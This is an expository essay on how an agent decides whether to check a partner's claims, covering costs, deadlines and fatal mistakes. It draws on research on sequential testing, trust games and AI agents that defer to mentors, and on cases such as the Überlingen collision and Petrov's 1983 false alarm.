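An agent can also undervalue checks by considering them one at a time. A single check was worth nothing for the 1,000-dollar parcel, but a second confirmation would lower the chance of a wrong address to 0.14% and the expected loss from shipping to 1.37 dollars. Suppose the agent checks up to twice, refuses at the first warning, and ships only if both reports confirm the address. It makes 1.82 checks on average and refuses 27% of the time. Its expected cost is 1.82 dollars for checks, 2.70 dollars for refusals and 1.00 dollar for wrong addresses. The total is 5.52 dollars, a little over half the cost of refusing without checking.

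For the 10,000-dollar parcel, even two checks can't change the agent's decision, so it has to plan for at least three. A program that considers only whether the next check would change its decision will refuse both parcels immediately. This mistake is most common when the stakes are high, because one report is then rarely enough to justify acting.

### Deadlines and shrinking rewards

The analysis so far assumes that every check uses the same amount of resources. If that holds and there is no deadline, the evidence thresholds stay constant. An agent that has made twenty checks should then demand as much evidence as one that has made two, because it can't recover the resources it used on earlier checks.

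Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, consider a decision-maker who must choose between two hypotheses before a deadline, without knowing exactly when it will come. The decision-maker is penalized for a wrong choice, for each time step, and for missing the deadline. They prove that the range of beliefs in which it is worth gathering more evidence can only narrow with time, and that it eventually closes if the deadline is certain to arrive. The decision-maker should therefore accept weaker evidence as the deadline approaches. In their simulations, each observation is right only 55% of the time, and the deadline comes after 40 steps on average. Just before a known deadline, the decision-maker should take another observation only if the two hypotheses are almost equally likely. Uncertainty about the deadline makes the range narrow earlier, because time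 could run out at any of several steps. A higher penalty per step also narrows it.

The proof requires two conditions. Missing the deadline must be at least half as bad as making a wrong choice, since otherwise the decision-maker might prefer to let time run out. Also, as time passes without the deadline arriving, the chance that it will arrive soon must rise or stay the same. A train that leaves at either noon or midnight breaks this second condition, because if it is still there at 12:05 p.m., it won't leave for almost twelve hours.

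Frazier and Yu's decision-maker has no safe option and must guess when time runs out. The agent with the parcel can refuse, so a deadline affects it differently. Suppose the courier leaves after a fixed number of further checks, and refusing still costs 10 dollars. Working backwards from the last check gives the following boundaries for the 10,000-dollar parcel.

| Checks left | Refuse at | Ship at |
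|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 2 net warnings | 4 net confirmations |
| 3 | 1 net warning | 4 net confirmations |
| 2 | equal numbers | 4 net confirmations |
| 1 | 1 net confirmation | 3 net confirmations |
| 0 | 2 net confirmations | 3 net confirmations |

As time runs out, the agent should refuse much sooner but ship only slightly sooner. With two checks left and no net evidence, it should refuse without using them, since even two confirmations wouldn't be enough to justify shipping. A deadline alone never justifies shipping this parcel after two net confirmations. Shipping would be justified if refusing also became more harmful, which is often what people mean when they call a decision urgent.

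The reward can also shrink gradually with time. Economists call this discounting, and represent it by multiplying the reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. A constant chance that the opportunity disappears at each step has the same effect on the expected reward. The more an agent expects to win, the more it loses by delaying to make a check. If γ is 0.9, a one-step delay reduces an expected reward of 90 dollars by 9 dollars, but reduces one of 10 dollars by only 1 dollar.

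The time a check takes may be uncertain too. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, study a decision-maker who can abandon a check that is taking too long, but then gets no result from it. If a database usually responds within a minute but occasionally hangs for an hour, giving up after five minutes and querying another is usually better than waiting.

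### Language models choosing between a check and a guess

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether language models stop checking at the right time when every check shrinks the reward. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do. Their simplest test is a version of what economists call the Pandora's box problem. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. At each step the model can either guess, which ends the game, or verify a box. Verifying shows for certain whether the box holds the prize, but multiplies the eventual reward by γ, a number less than 1.

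The best policy is to compare guessing the most likely box with verifying it first, and choose whichever is worth more. If q is the probability that the box holds the prize, guessing is worth q and verifying is worth γ × (q + (1 − q) × V), where V is the value of playing on with the remaining boxes. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the boxes have probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and γ is 0.2. Guessing the second box is worth 0.68. Verifying it first is worth only 0.19, even though the model would then almost certainly find the prize. Ding and colleagues also give a shorter rule, to guess if q exceeds γ and verify otherwise, but it isn't always right. With three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.4, guessing is worth 0.33 and verifying 0.27, although q is below γ. They scored the models against the full calculation.

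The Calibrate-Then-Act method gives the model an estimate of the relevant probabilities before it chooses. In Pandora's box, it states these probabilities in the prompt. The table shows results on 100 games, with and without the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Condition | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no thinking | 11% | 0.441 |
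| No probabilities, thinking | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no thinking | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, thinking | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best possible policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The rise from 23% to 94% is partly due to added information, since without the probabilities no reasoning could tell the model which box was most likely to hold the prize. In one published example without them, the model assumed that the boxes were equally likely and correctly worked out that it should guess at once. Comparing 20% with 94% is more informative, because the model had the same probabilities in both conditions. In the example above, when the model did not think first, it checked the 4% box and then the 68% box, and by the time it guessed, any prize had shrunk to 0.04.

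Outside such games, someone has to estimate the probabilities. For 1,000 factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, then corrected its figures using its record on other questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. The model could answer at once or first retrieve a document, which multiplied its reward by between 0.1 and 0.65. Always retrieving raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but lowered the average reward from 0.226 to 0.213. With thinking turned on, the model's average reward was 0.283 without the estimates and 0.293 with them. With thinking turned off, it retrieved for 97.7% of questions and had the highest accuracy, 61.9%, but its average reward was only 0.244.

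In the third task, the model had to write code to read a data file whose format it didn't know, though the filename gave hints. It could test features of the format first, or run code straight away and learn from any errors. Ding and colleagues trained one version by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers but reducing the reward for each test and code run. It learned to test first in every case, even when the penalty for running code was smaller than the penalty for testing. A second version received the same training plus estimates from a small program that predicted the format from the filename. It adapted to the penalties, but its average reward was only slightly higher, 0.268 compared with 0.259. The difference was statistically significant when the penalty for running code was no larger than for a test, but not when it was two or four times as large.

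These tasks leave out much of what makes the parcel and the passage difficult. The tests of boxes and file formats are always right, and a wrong answer only forfeits the reward. The question-answering task allows only one retrieval, so it can't show whether a model would make two checks that are useful only together. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that models may need stronger reasoning to judge the value of several checks in advance. They also found that the average reward depended on the quality of the estimates. It fell from 0.269 to 0.251 when they replaced the filename predictions with equal probabilities for every format, and to 0.203 when they gave the model predictions that were 95% confident in wrong formats.

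## What changes when a mistake can kill

In the examples so far, an agent that acts on a false claim usually takes a loss and continues. If it sends one parcel to the wrong address, it can still ship the next. An agent that dies also loses everything it would have gained later. Someone had to pick the rescuer's L of 1,000 minutes, but when a mistake can kill the agent, L depends on how much future the agent has and how good that future would be.

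### The price of a lost future

An agent receives one claim per round. If it acts on a true claim, it earns 1. If it acts on a false one, it earns nothing and dies. Refusing a claim earns nothing but is safe. A share p of the claims are false, and other causes, such as accidents, kill the agent with probability h at the end of each round.

Let V be the total pay that the agent can expect, from this round on, if it trusts every claim. With probability 1 − p the claim is true and the agent earns 1. It then has a 1 − h chance of reaching the next round, where its prospects are the same as before. So

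V = (1 − p) × (1 + (1 − h) × V), which gives V = (1 − p) / (h + p × (1 − h)).

Acting on a false claim costs the agent (1 − h) × V, the pay it could expect from later rounds. Economists call this the continuation value, and here it is L. A perfect check saves L with probability p, so the most it can be worth is

p × L = p × (1 − p) × (1 − h) / (h + p × (1 − h)).

Comparing a lifetime of checking with a lifetime of trusting gives the same limit. The table shows the results, in units of one round's pay, when 1% of claims are false.

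| Chance of dying from other causes, per round (h) | Loss from death (L) | Most a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 65.9 | 0.66 |
| 2% | 32.6 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 0.04 |

The claims are equally dangerous in every row, but the agent in the last row has little future pay to lose. If a check costs 0.1, an agent with h = 2% should check every claim, which raises its expected total pay from 33.2 to 44.5. With h = 20%, checking every claim would lower it from 4.8 to 4.5. Other dangers are therefore a reason to check less, as long as checking doesn't reduce them. If nothing else could kill the agent, a check would be worth up to 0.99, an average round's entire pay. It can't be worth more, because an agent that spent all its earnings on checks would gain nothing by surviving.

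The same reasoning applies to an agent whose work ends on a known date. If h = 2% and each check costs 0.1, the agent should stop checking thirteen rounds before the end, when the remaining pay is too small to justify the cost. That would be terrible advice for a rescuer about to retire, who has a life outside work and people who depend on them. The "pay" in the model has to count everything a death would destroy, including what other people would lose.

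### Small risks over many decisions

A 1% risk of death that may seem acceptable for one decision will probably kill an agent that takes it often enough. An agent that takes it 69 times has about an even chance of surviving, and one that takes it 1,000 times has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. If 1,000 agents each took the risk once, about ten would die.

The rescuer's look left a 1.2% chance of danger after a report of "clear". Someone who went through 50 such passages would have a 54% chance of surviving. If three independent looks confirmed each passage, the danger would fall to 0.015% per passage, and the chance of surviving all 50 would rise to over 99%. To have a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions, an agent must keep the average risk to about 1 in 20,000 per decision.

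The formula for V already accounts for this, since future rounds carry the same risk. An agent goes wrong if it ignores risks just because each one is small. Later risks that it can't avoid have the opposite effect, because they shorten its expected future, so it has less to lose now.

### When the delay is fatal too

Checking may also be dangerous. A rescuer who stops to look may be standing under a ceiling that is about to fall. Suppose a perfect check kills the agent with probability d, and refusing a false claim kills it with probability k, perhaps because the other route is unsafe. Acting on a false claim is always fatal. An agent that trusts survives with probability 1 − p. An agent that checks must first survive the check, and then dies only if the claim is false and the refusal kills it. Checking therefore gives the better chance of survival only when

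(1 − d) × (1 − p × k) > 1 − p.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being false (p = 0.1), and an agent that rejects it still has a 25% chance of dying (k = 0.25). The agent should check the claim only if the risk of dying from the delay (d) is below about 7.7%. If each minute's delay carries a 1% risk of death, it has a little under eight minutes. The limit is below 10% because discovering the error doesn't make the agent safe. If the check is right only nine times in ten, and rejecting a true claim is as dangerous as rejecting a false one, the limit falls to 4.8%. If the partner's claims are false only 1% of the time, even a perfect check is worthwhile only if its delay carries less than a 0.75% risk of death.

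Refusing at once may be better than trusting or checking. If the risk of death from refusing, k, is only 5% whether or not the claim is true, refusing gives a 95% chance of survival, compared with 90% for trusting. Even a perfect check is then better than refusing only if the risk of death from checking, d, is below 4.5%.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before a mid-air collision over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot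 pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended, and they collided about 36 seconds after the automatic instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

Asking the controller again would probably not have helped. He was working alone at two workstations, didn't know about the instruction to climb, and told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger tried to call him but couldn't get through.

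The crew had no clear rule to follow. The BFU found that the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. In October 2002 it recommended that pilots follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization gave the system priority in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

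A passage from the investigators' report, which a pilots' forum quotes in *Investigation Report May 2004*, explains that crews shouldn't stop to consult the controller or their other instruments because the time left might be too short to avoid a collision. The rule also makes the instructions safer to follow. Climbing is safe only if the other aircraft doesn't climb as well, so each crew needs to know that the other will obey. As with the passengers in James's train robbery, it is safer for each to trust when everyone does. The people who write the rule can compare the reliability of the two sources at leisure, so the crew doesn't have to do it in half a minute.

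### Treating death as infinitely bad

Some people object to putting any finite number on a death. They may say that no amount of saved time or money could make up for it, so L should be infinite.

If death counts as an infinite loss, any positive probability of death gives an infinite expected loss. The rescuer may die in the passage, on the way round, or while standing still to look. All three options then have the same infinite expected loss, even if one is a thousand times as dangerous as another, so the rescuer can't use the calculation to choose between them. If one option carried no risk to the rescuer, the rescuer would have to take it, even if everyone trapped in the building died as a result.

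One repair is to choose the option with the lowest probability of death, and consider other losses only to break ties. This gives an answer, but exact ties almost never happen, so in practice only the rescuer's own survival would count. The rescuer would have to take an hour's detour to reduce the risk of death by one in a billion. Few people live like this. Suppose crossing a road carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death and saves a minute. Someone who crosses treats death as no worse than losing ten million minutes, or about 19 years.

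A finite L can still express as much caution as anyone wants, since a large enough value makes any given reduction in risk worth an hour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a large finite loss in this way. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it consider a reward of −L possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another program. It also hands over control at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

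Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove, roughly, that it won't do anything dangerous that has a simple description unless a mentor does it first. The ideal agent in the proofs can't be computed, so the results don't directly cover any real system. The results still show why the loss L has to be finite. If L were infinite, even the slightest chance of the loss would push the expected value below the threshold, and the agent would never act on its own.

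### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Death is an extreme case of an irreversible outcome. Economists have studied milder ones, such as flooding a valley, since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates that paper's argument as a choice between preserving and developing a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and its later benefits become known only at the start of the second period.

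Suppose a developer claims a dam will be worth building. It would bring in 10 million dollars in the first period. In the second, it would bring in 100 million with probability 0.6 or lose 120 million with probability 0.4, an average gain of 12 million. Building now is therefore worth 22 million on average. A planner who waits gives up the first 10 million but builds only if the news is good, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 million on average, so the planner should wait.

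A planner who replaced the uncertain benefits with their average would value waiting at only 12 million and build at once. The difference between 60 million and 12 million is the option value, which Fisher interprets as the value of the information that will arrive while the planner can still choose. He proves that it is never negative, even for a planner who isn't averse to risk. He also admits that he and generations of other analysts used averages instead. If the planner would learn nothing by waiting, the option value would be zero and building at once would be right.

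Some AI systems plan with averages too. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers programs that learn to predict what will happen next. Training them to minimise squared error pushes their predictions towards the average of the possible outcomes. The paper proves that a planner which knows only this average can't avoid an irreversible outcome, because it can't distinguish between two actions with the same average result, even if only one of them risks disaster.

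Few decisions are as irreversible as launching nuclear missiles. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported an American missile launch. According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the system gave the alert its highest reliability rating and then reported four more missiles. Operators of a separate radar system told him they had seen nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he thought the odds that the alarm was false were only 50-50, and waited 23 minutes to be sure that no missiles had arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) explains that the satellite system had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for a launch.

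The five reports came from the same source, like databases that copy the same record, so the radar was a better check. Petrov knew the radar was more reliable, but it could detect missiles only well after launch. The lack of a radar detection was therefore weak evidence against an attack at first, and it became stronger with each minute.

Attacks are rare, so most alarms about them may be false even if the system is good, as with warnings about passages that are rarely dangerous. But even if the alarm was as likely to be real as false, the two possible errors had very different consequences. Confirming a false alarm could have led to nuclear war, while dismissing a real one would have given the leadership some minutes less warning. Those minutes mattered, but Soviet planners had designed their forces to survive a first strike and retaliate.

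Petrov may not have prevented a war single-handedly. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Los Angeles Times that the leadership would have waited for radars to confirm an attack before retaliating. If so, the Soviet system already had a sensible rule for an irreversible act, which was to wait for a second source that didn't share the first one's faults.

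### Learning by asking for help

Waiting helps only if information arrives, and many learning programs get their information by trying every action to see what happens. This is useless if the wrong action is fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so no method can guarantee a good result. Some measures of success hide this problem because they compare the agent's performance only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent that chose wrongly then gets a perfect score, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

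In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model an agent that sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds, which is its chance of surviving every round. The agent never observes the probabilities. This is realistic, since a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how close they came to crashing.

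The agent can learn from the mentor's answers because of an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. The extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls to zero, then in the worst case its chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the agent learns nothing about the right action in one section from an answer in another.

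Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent has to guess in them. If the extra risk is as large as the assumption allows, with a proportionality constant of 1, each wrong guess carries at most a 1-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 80,000.

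The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes aren't fatal. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, and it also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor hasn't taken in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the others limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

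With this algorithm, the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero, and so does the gap between their chances of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds. This guarantee is much stronger than the standard ones in learning theory, which let the total number of mistakes grow without limit as long as the average per round falls.

The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. The bound on the number of questions, ignoring constants and logarithms, is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, this allows questions in 10% of rounds for n = 1 and 72% for n = 10. For n = 10, the corresponding bound on the extra risk of catastrophe is about 50%. These are worst-case limits, so the algorithm may do much better in practice, but they guarantee little for an agent in a complicated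 world.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward where some errors are irreversible. The agent asks for help less and less often, and its average reward approaches the mentor's. In both papers the agent is only about as safe as its mentor, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without a nearly always safe mentor. The mentor also answers before the agent has to act, so asking never causes a fatal delay. When the crew over Überlingen listened to the controller, they had neither a nearly always safe mentor nor the assurance of an answer before they had to act.

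### An adviser that answers at random

People often don't know how good an adviser is. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to advice in that situation, using two simulated drone-warfare experiments with 135 and 423 participants. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or ally, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its answers were random.

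When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to kill at similar rates, 61.9% and 66.7%. A robot that looked and talked like a person had only slightly more influence than a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the agreement gave them no new information.

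Changing one's mind wasn't necessarily unreasonable for a participant who believed the robot was better at the task, but it was a mistake to believe this without evidence. Participants never found out whether an answer was right, so they couldn't easily discover that the advice was worthless, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 65% of the time, and believes that an independent adviser is right 80% of the time, should think the adviser has a 68% chance of being right when they disagree.

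The decision to fire is harder to defend. Even with those beliefs, someone who had seen an ally and heard the robot say "enemy" should still have thought there was a 32% chance that firing would kill civilians. Anyone who thought killing civilians was much worse than letting an enemy escape should have withdrawn. Participants did show some caution, since they were less likely to abandon an initial judgement of "ally" than one of "enemy".

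The participants were students and people recruited online, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Military decision-makers might behave differently. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned a robot's moral judgement, and none wrote that they had followed it blindly. But people may resist a machine's moral advice and still accept its account of what was in a picture. Their written reasons may also not match what they do.

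In *Study* (2024), UC Merced's summary of the drone experiments, Holbrook recommends "a consistent application of doubt". This advice suits a task in which participants had unlimited time to think and withdrawing was always possible. It would have been poor advice for the crew of the Tupolev, who had to act on a machine's instruction within seconds.

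## Learning from a partner's record when checks can stop

The participants in the drone experiments never found out whether the robot was right, so they couldn't build a record of its accuracy. An agent that deals with the same partner many times and checks at least some of its claims can use the results to estimate p. Suppose for now that the partner's mistakes are honest.

### From a record to a probability

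A partner that has been right 20 times out of 20 may still be wrong next time. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how much such a record proves. Suppose the partner errs at a fixed but unknown rate e, and the agent starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. A partner with error rate e makes n correct claims in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so a clean record favors low rates. Averaging e over all the possible rates, with these probabilities as weights, gives

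p = ∫ e(1 − e)ⁿ de / ∫ (1 − e)ⁿ de = 1 / (n + 2).

After 20 clean claims, p is therefore 1 in 22. If the record contains errors, p is (errors + 1) / (claims + 2).

A perfect check stops being worthwhile once p is low enough. Trusting the claim costs p × L on average, and checking it costs c + p × K, because the agent refuses only false claims. It should therefore drop the check when

p < c / (L − K).

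The table uses the shipping example, where a check costs 1 dollar and refusing costs 10.

| Parcel's value (L) | Drop the check when p is below | Clean claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 in 21 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 in 90 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 989 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,990 | 9,989 |

It takes roughly (L − K) / c clean claims to build a good enough record. For a 1,000-dollar parcel, that means checking 989 claims, which costs 989 dollars, about as much as the parcel.

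If the rescuer's own look is never wrong, checks can stop after 187 clean calls from the same teammate, or 1,987 if a death counts as 10,000 minutes. Few teammates will ever have made that many. Even a record of that length is weak evidence about a long future. After n clean claims, the chance that the next m are also all true is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), so a partner has only an even chance of getting through another run of about the same length without a mistake. An agent that wants a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 unchecked claims needs about 19,000 clean ones first.

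Asking other agents about a partner's record may not help. If acting on a false claim is fatal, every surviving agent that trusted the partner will report a clean record, however unreliable the partner is.

The uniform prior starts p at 50%, but a less pessimistic prior of the same kind changes little. If the agent begins as though it had already seen ten claims, one of them false, it still needs 981 clean claims for the 1,000-dollar parcel. A reason to think the partner might never err at all makes a large difference. If the agent gives that a 50% chance and otherwise keeps the uniform prior, p after n clean claims is 1 / (n + 2)², and 30 clean claims are enough. A program that verifies formal proofs might deserve such a prior, unlike a tired teammate in a dusty building. When errors can be fatal, the record alone will almost never be long enough, so most of the case for trusting has to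 come from knowing how the partner arrives at its claims.

### Checking in order to learn

The rule for dropping checks is based on one claim at a time, so it undervalues early checks. Suppose a partner will supply 100 addresses for 31-dollar parcels. There is a 10% chance that the partner is careless and gets one address in five wrong, and otherwise it is never wrong. That makes p 2%, below the threshold of 1 in 21, so an agent that looks only at the present claim will trust it. If only checks reveal errors, this agent will learn nothing and will trust all the later claims too.

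A check on the first address has a 2% chance of finding an error. Finding one saves 21 dollars on that claim and shows that the partner is careless. The agent can then check every later address, which lowers the average cost per claim from 6.20 dollars to 3 dollars and saves about 317 dollars over the other 99 claims. The first check is worth 6.76 dollars on average, of which only 42 cents comes from the first claim. The best plan is to check the first nine addresses and, if they are all correct, trust the other 91. Its expected cost is 42 dollars, compared with 62 for trusting every claim and 120 for checking every claim.

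Computer scientists call this kind of problem apple tasting. *Apple Tasting* (2023) analyzes a version in which a learner gives one of two answers in each case, and only one of those answers lets it see the truth. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose which case to judge next. Both use the usual standard of learning theory, which requires the share of decisions that are mistakes to shrink toward zero. That standard is too weak when one mistake can be fatal.

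One remedy is to check some claims at random even when they look safe. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses random checks to train a program that predicts when a rule of thumb will give the wrong action. Without them, the program would receive the right action only when it predicted that the rule was wrong, so its training data would never include the errors it missed.

Factories have long used a similar rule. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge in which an inspector examines every item until a set number in a row are sound, then examines only a fraction. If the inspector finds a defect, he goes back to examining every item. The plan suits goods for which a few defects are acceptable. An inspector who samples one item in ten will, on average, pass nine defective items before catching one, whether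 defects are common or rare. If the first false claim could kill the agent, an agent that checks one claim in ten has only a 10% chance of catching that claim in time.

### Records that mislead or go out of date

A partner may be reliable at one task and poor at another. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes an early computer model that defined trust in a machine as the probability of a correct action given both the machine and the situation. Suppose a partner has made 1,000 correct claims, 990 about street addresses and 10 about drug doses. Pooling them puts p, the chance that the next dose is wrong, at 1 in 1,002, while counting doses alone puts it at 1 in 12. The imitation-learning program keeps a separate count for each action, partly because the much more common actions would otherwise swamp the rest. Separate records are shorter, though,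 so they take more checks to build. A compromise is to count each correct address as a fraction of a correct dose, but the agent then has to judge how much the two tasks have in common.

Partners also change, since a program may get an update or a teammate may grow tired. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the weight of all earlier evidence by a number slightly below 1 each time a new claim arrives. If that number is 0.99, even an endless run of clean claims counts as only 100, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Then p never falls below 1 in 102, and the agent should always run the check for a parcel worth 112 dollars or more. To skip the check for a 1,000-dollar parcel, the agent would have to believe that evidence loses no more than about 0.1% of its weight per claim.

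Discounting also determines how often to check once trust is established. For the 31-dollar parcel, the agent no longer has to check every claim after 21 clean ones. But each unchecked claim then shrinks the record, so the agent must still check about one claim in five to keep it long enough.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) treats trust as a strategy of checking a partner closely at first and only occasionally later. It studies this strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Finding out what the partner did lowers a player's payoff by 0.25, since checking can take time, as when a buyer has to tell whether goods are genuine.

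The players follow one of five strategies. Two of them, always cooperating and always defecting, need no checks. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so it must check every round, which lowers its payoff. The trust-based cooperator starts the same way, but once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, it cooperates by default and checks with a probability of only 25% per round. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat permanently. The trust-based defector cooperates until it has gained the partner's trust and then always defects.

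These payoffs give the following totals over 50 rounds.

| Player | Partner | Player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 37.5 |
| Trust-based cooperator | Trust-based cooperator | 46.3 |
| Trust-based cooperator | Trust-based defector | −12.5 |
| Trust-based defector | Trust-based cooperator | 10.3 |

Two trusting players save most of the cost of checking. A defector earns little here because the cooperator notices after four rounds on average. If the cooperator checked only one round in 50, a defector would earn about 64, while a loyal partner would earn 49. The betrayed player loses 10.75 by paying to check a partner it already knows will defect. A sensible agent would avoid that loss by no longer checking or by finding another partner.

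Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3. Above that, the population mostly defected. An intermediate checking probability worked best, because frequent checks waste money and rare ones make exploitation easier. When checks were cheap and trusting players seldom made them, adding the trust-based strategies to the population reduced cooperation.

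When Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 1,000 in interactions of about 20 rounds, trust-based cooperators almost disappeared and trust-based defectors took over. Trust survived at high stakes in longer interactions, because many rounds of cooperation could make up for a few betrayals. But players in this model trust a partner after three good rounds whatever the stakes, whereas the rule for dropping checks requires a longer record as L grows. Betrayal also never ends the game, so players always have later rounds in which to recover their losses.

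*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds honest mistakes. After a single slip, two tit-for-tat players who notice every defection can keep retaliating for a long time. A trusting player doesn't see slips in rounds it doesn't check, so cooperation continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when players slipped in 2% to 3% of rounds. Not checking has no such advantage in the parcel example, and the advantage depends on players being able to withstand the mistakes. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed both the threshold and the checking probability in advance, and that their players can never regain lost trust.

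### How people ration their checks

People ration checks in much the same way. Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify?*, had 152 students play a twelve-round game in pairs. In each round, one player could take a safe 15 tokens or trust the other, who then either shared the gains, leaving the first player with 30 tokens, or kept most of them, leaving the first player with 5. In one version, first players could check what their partner had done for free, and did so all 233 times they trusted. In another version, checking cost 5 tokens, and they checked only 119 of the 254 times they trusted. They checked often in the early rounds, but after round 5 most trusting players didn't check. They trusted about as often in both versions, 69% of the time when checking was free and 71% when it cost tokens.

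These checks came too late to prevent a loss in the same round. Their only practical use was to inform later choices, so it made sense to buy them early. But learning doesn't explain all the trust. The journal version, *Trust, but verify?* (2017), adds a condition in which players could never see what their partners did, yet they still earned almost half of the possible gains. Players' beliefs about their partners hardly differed between conditions, which suggests that many were trusting before the experiment began.

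With several partners, people also have to choose whom to learn about. Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, gave each participant 40 points per round to keep or divide among three computer-controlled partners. Telling half the participants that the partners were other people made little difference to the results. For 70 rounds, each partner returned three times what it received. One was available every round, one about every third round and one about every sixth. Participants sent more and more to the first and less to the others, which Collins and Juvina interpret as trust fading when contact is rare. A simpler explanation is that points offered to an absent partner came back with no gain, so the always-available partner was the best investment even for someone who trusted all three equally.

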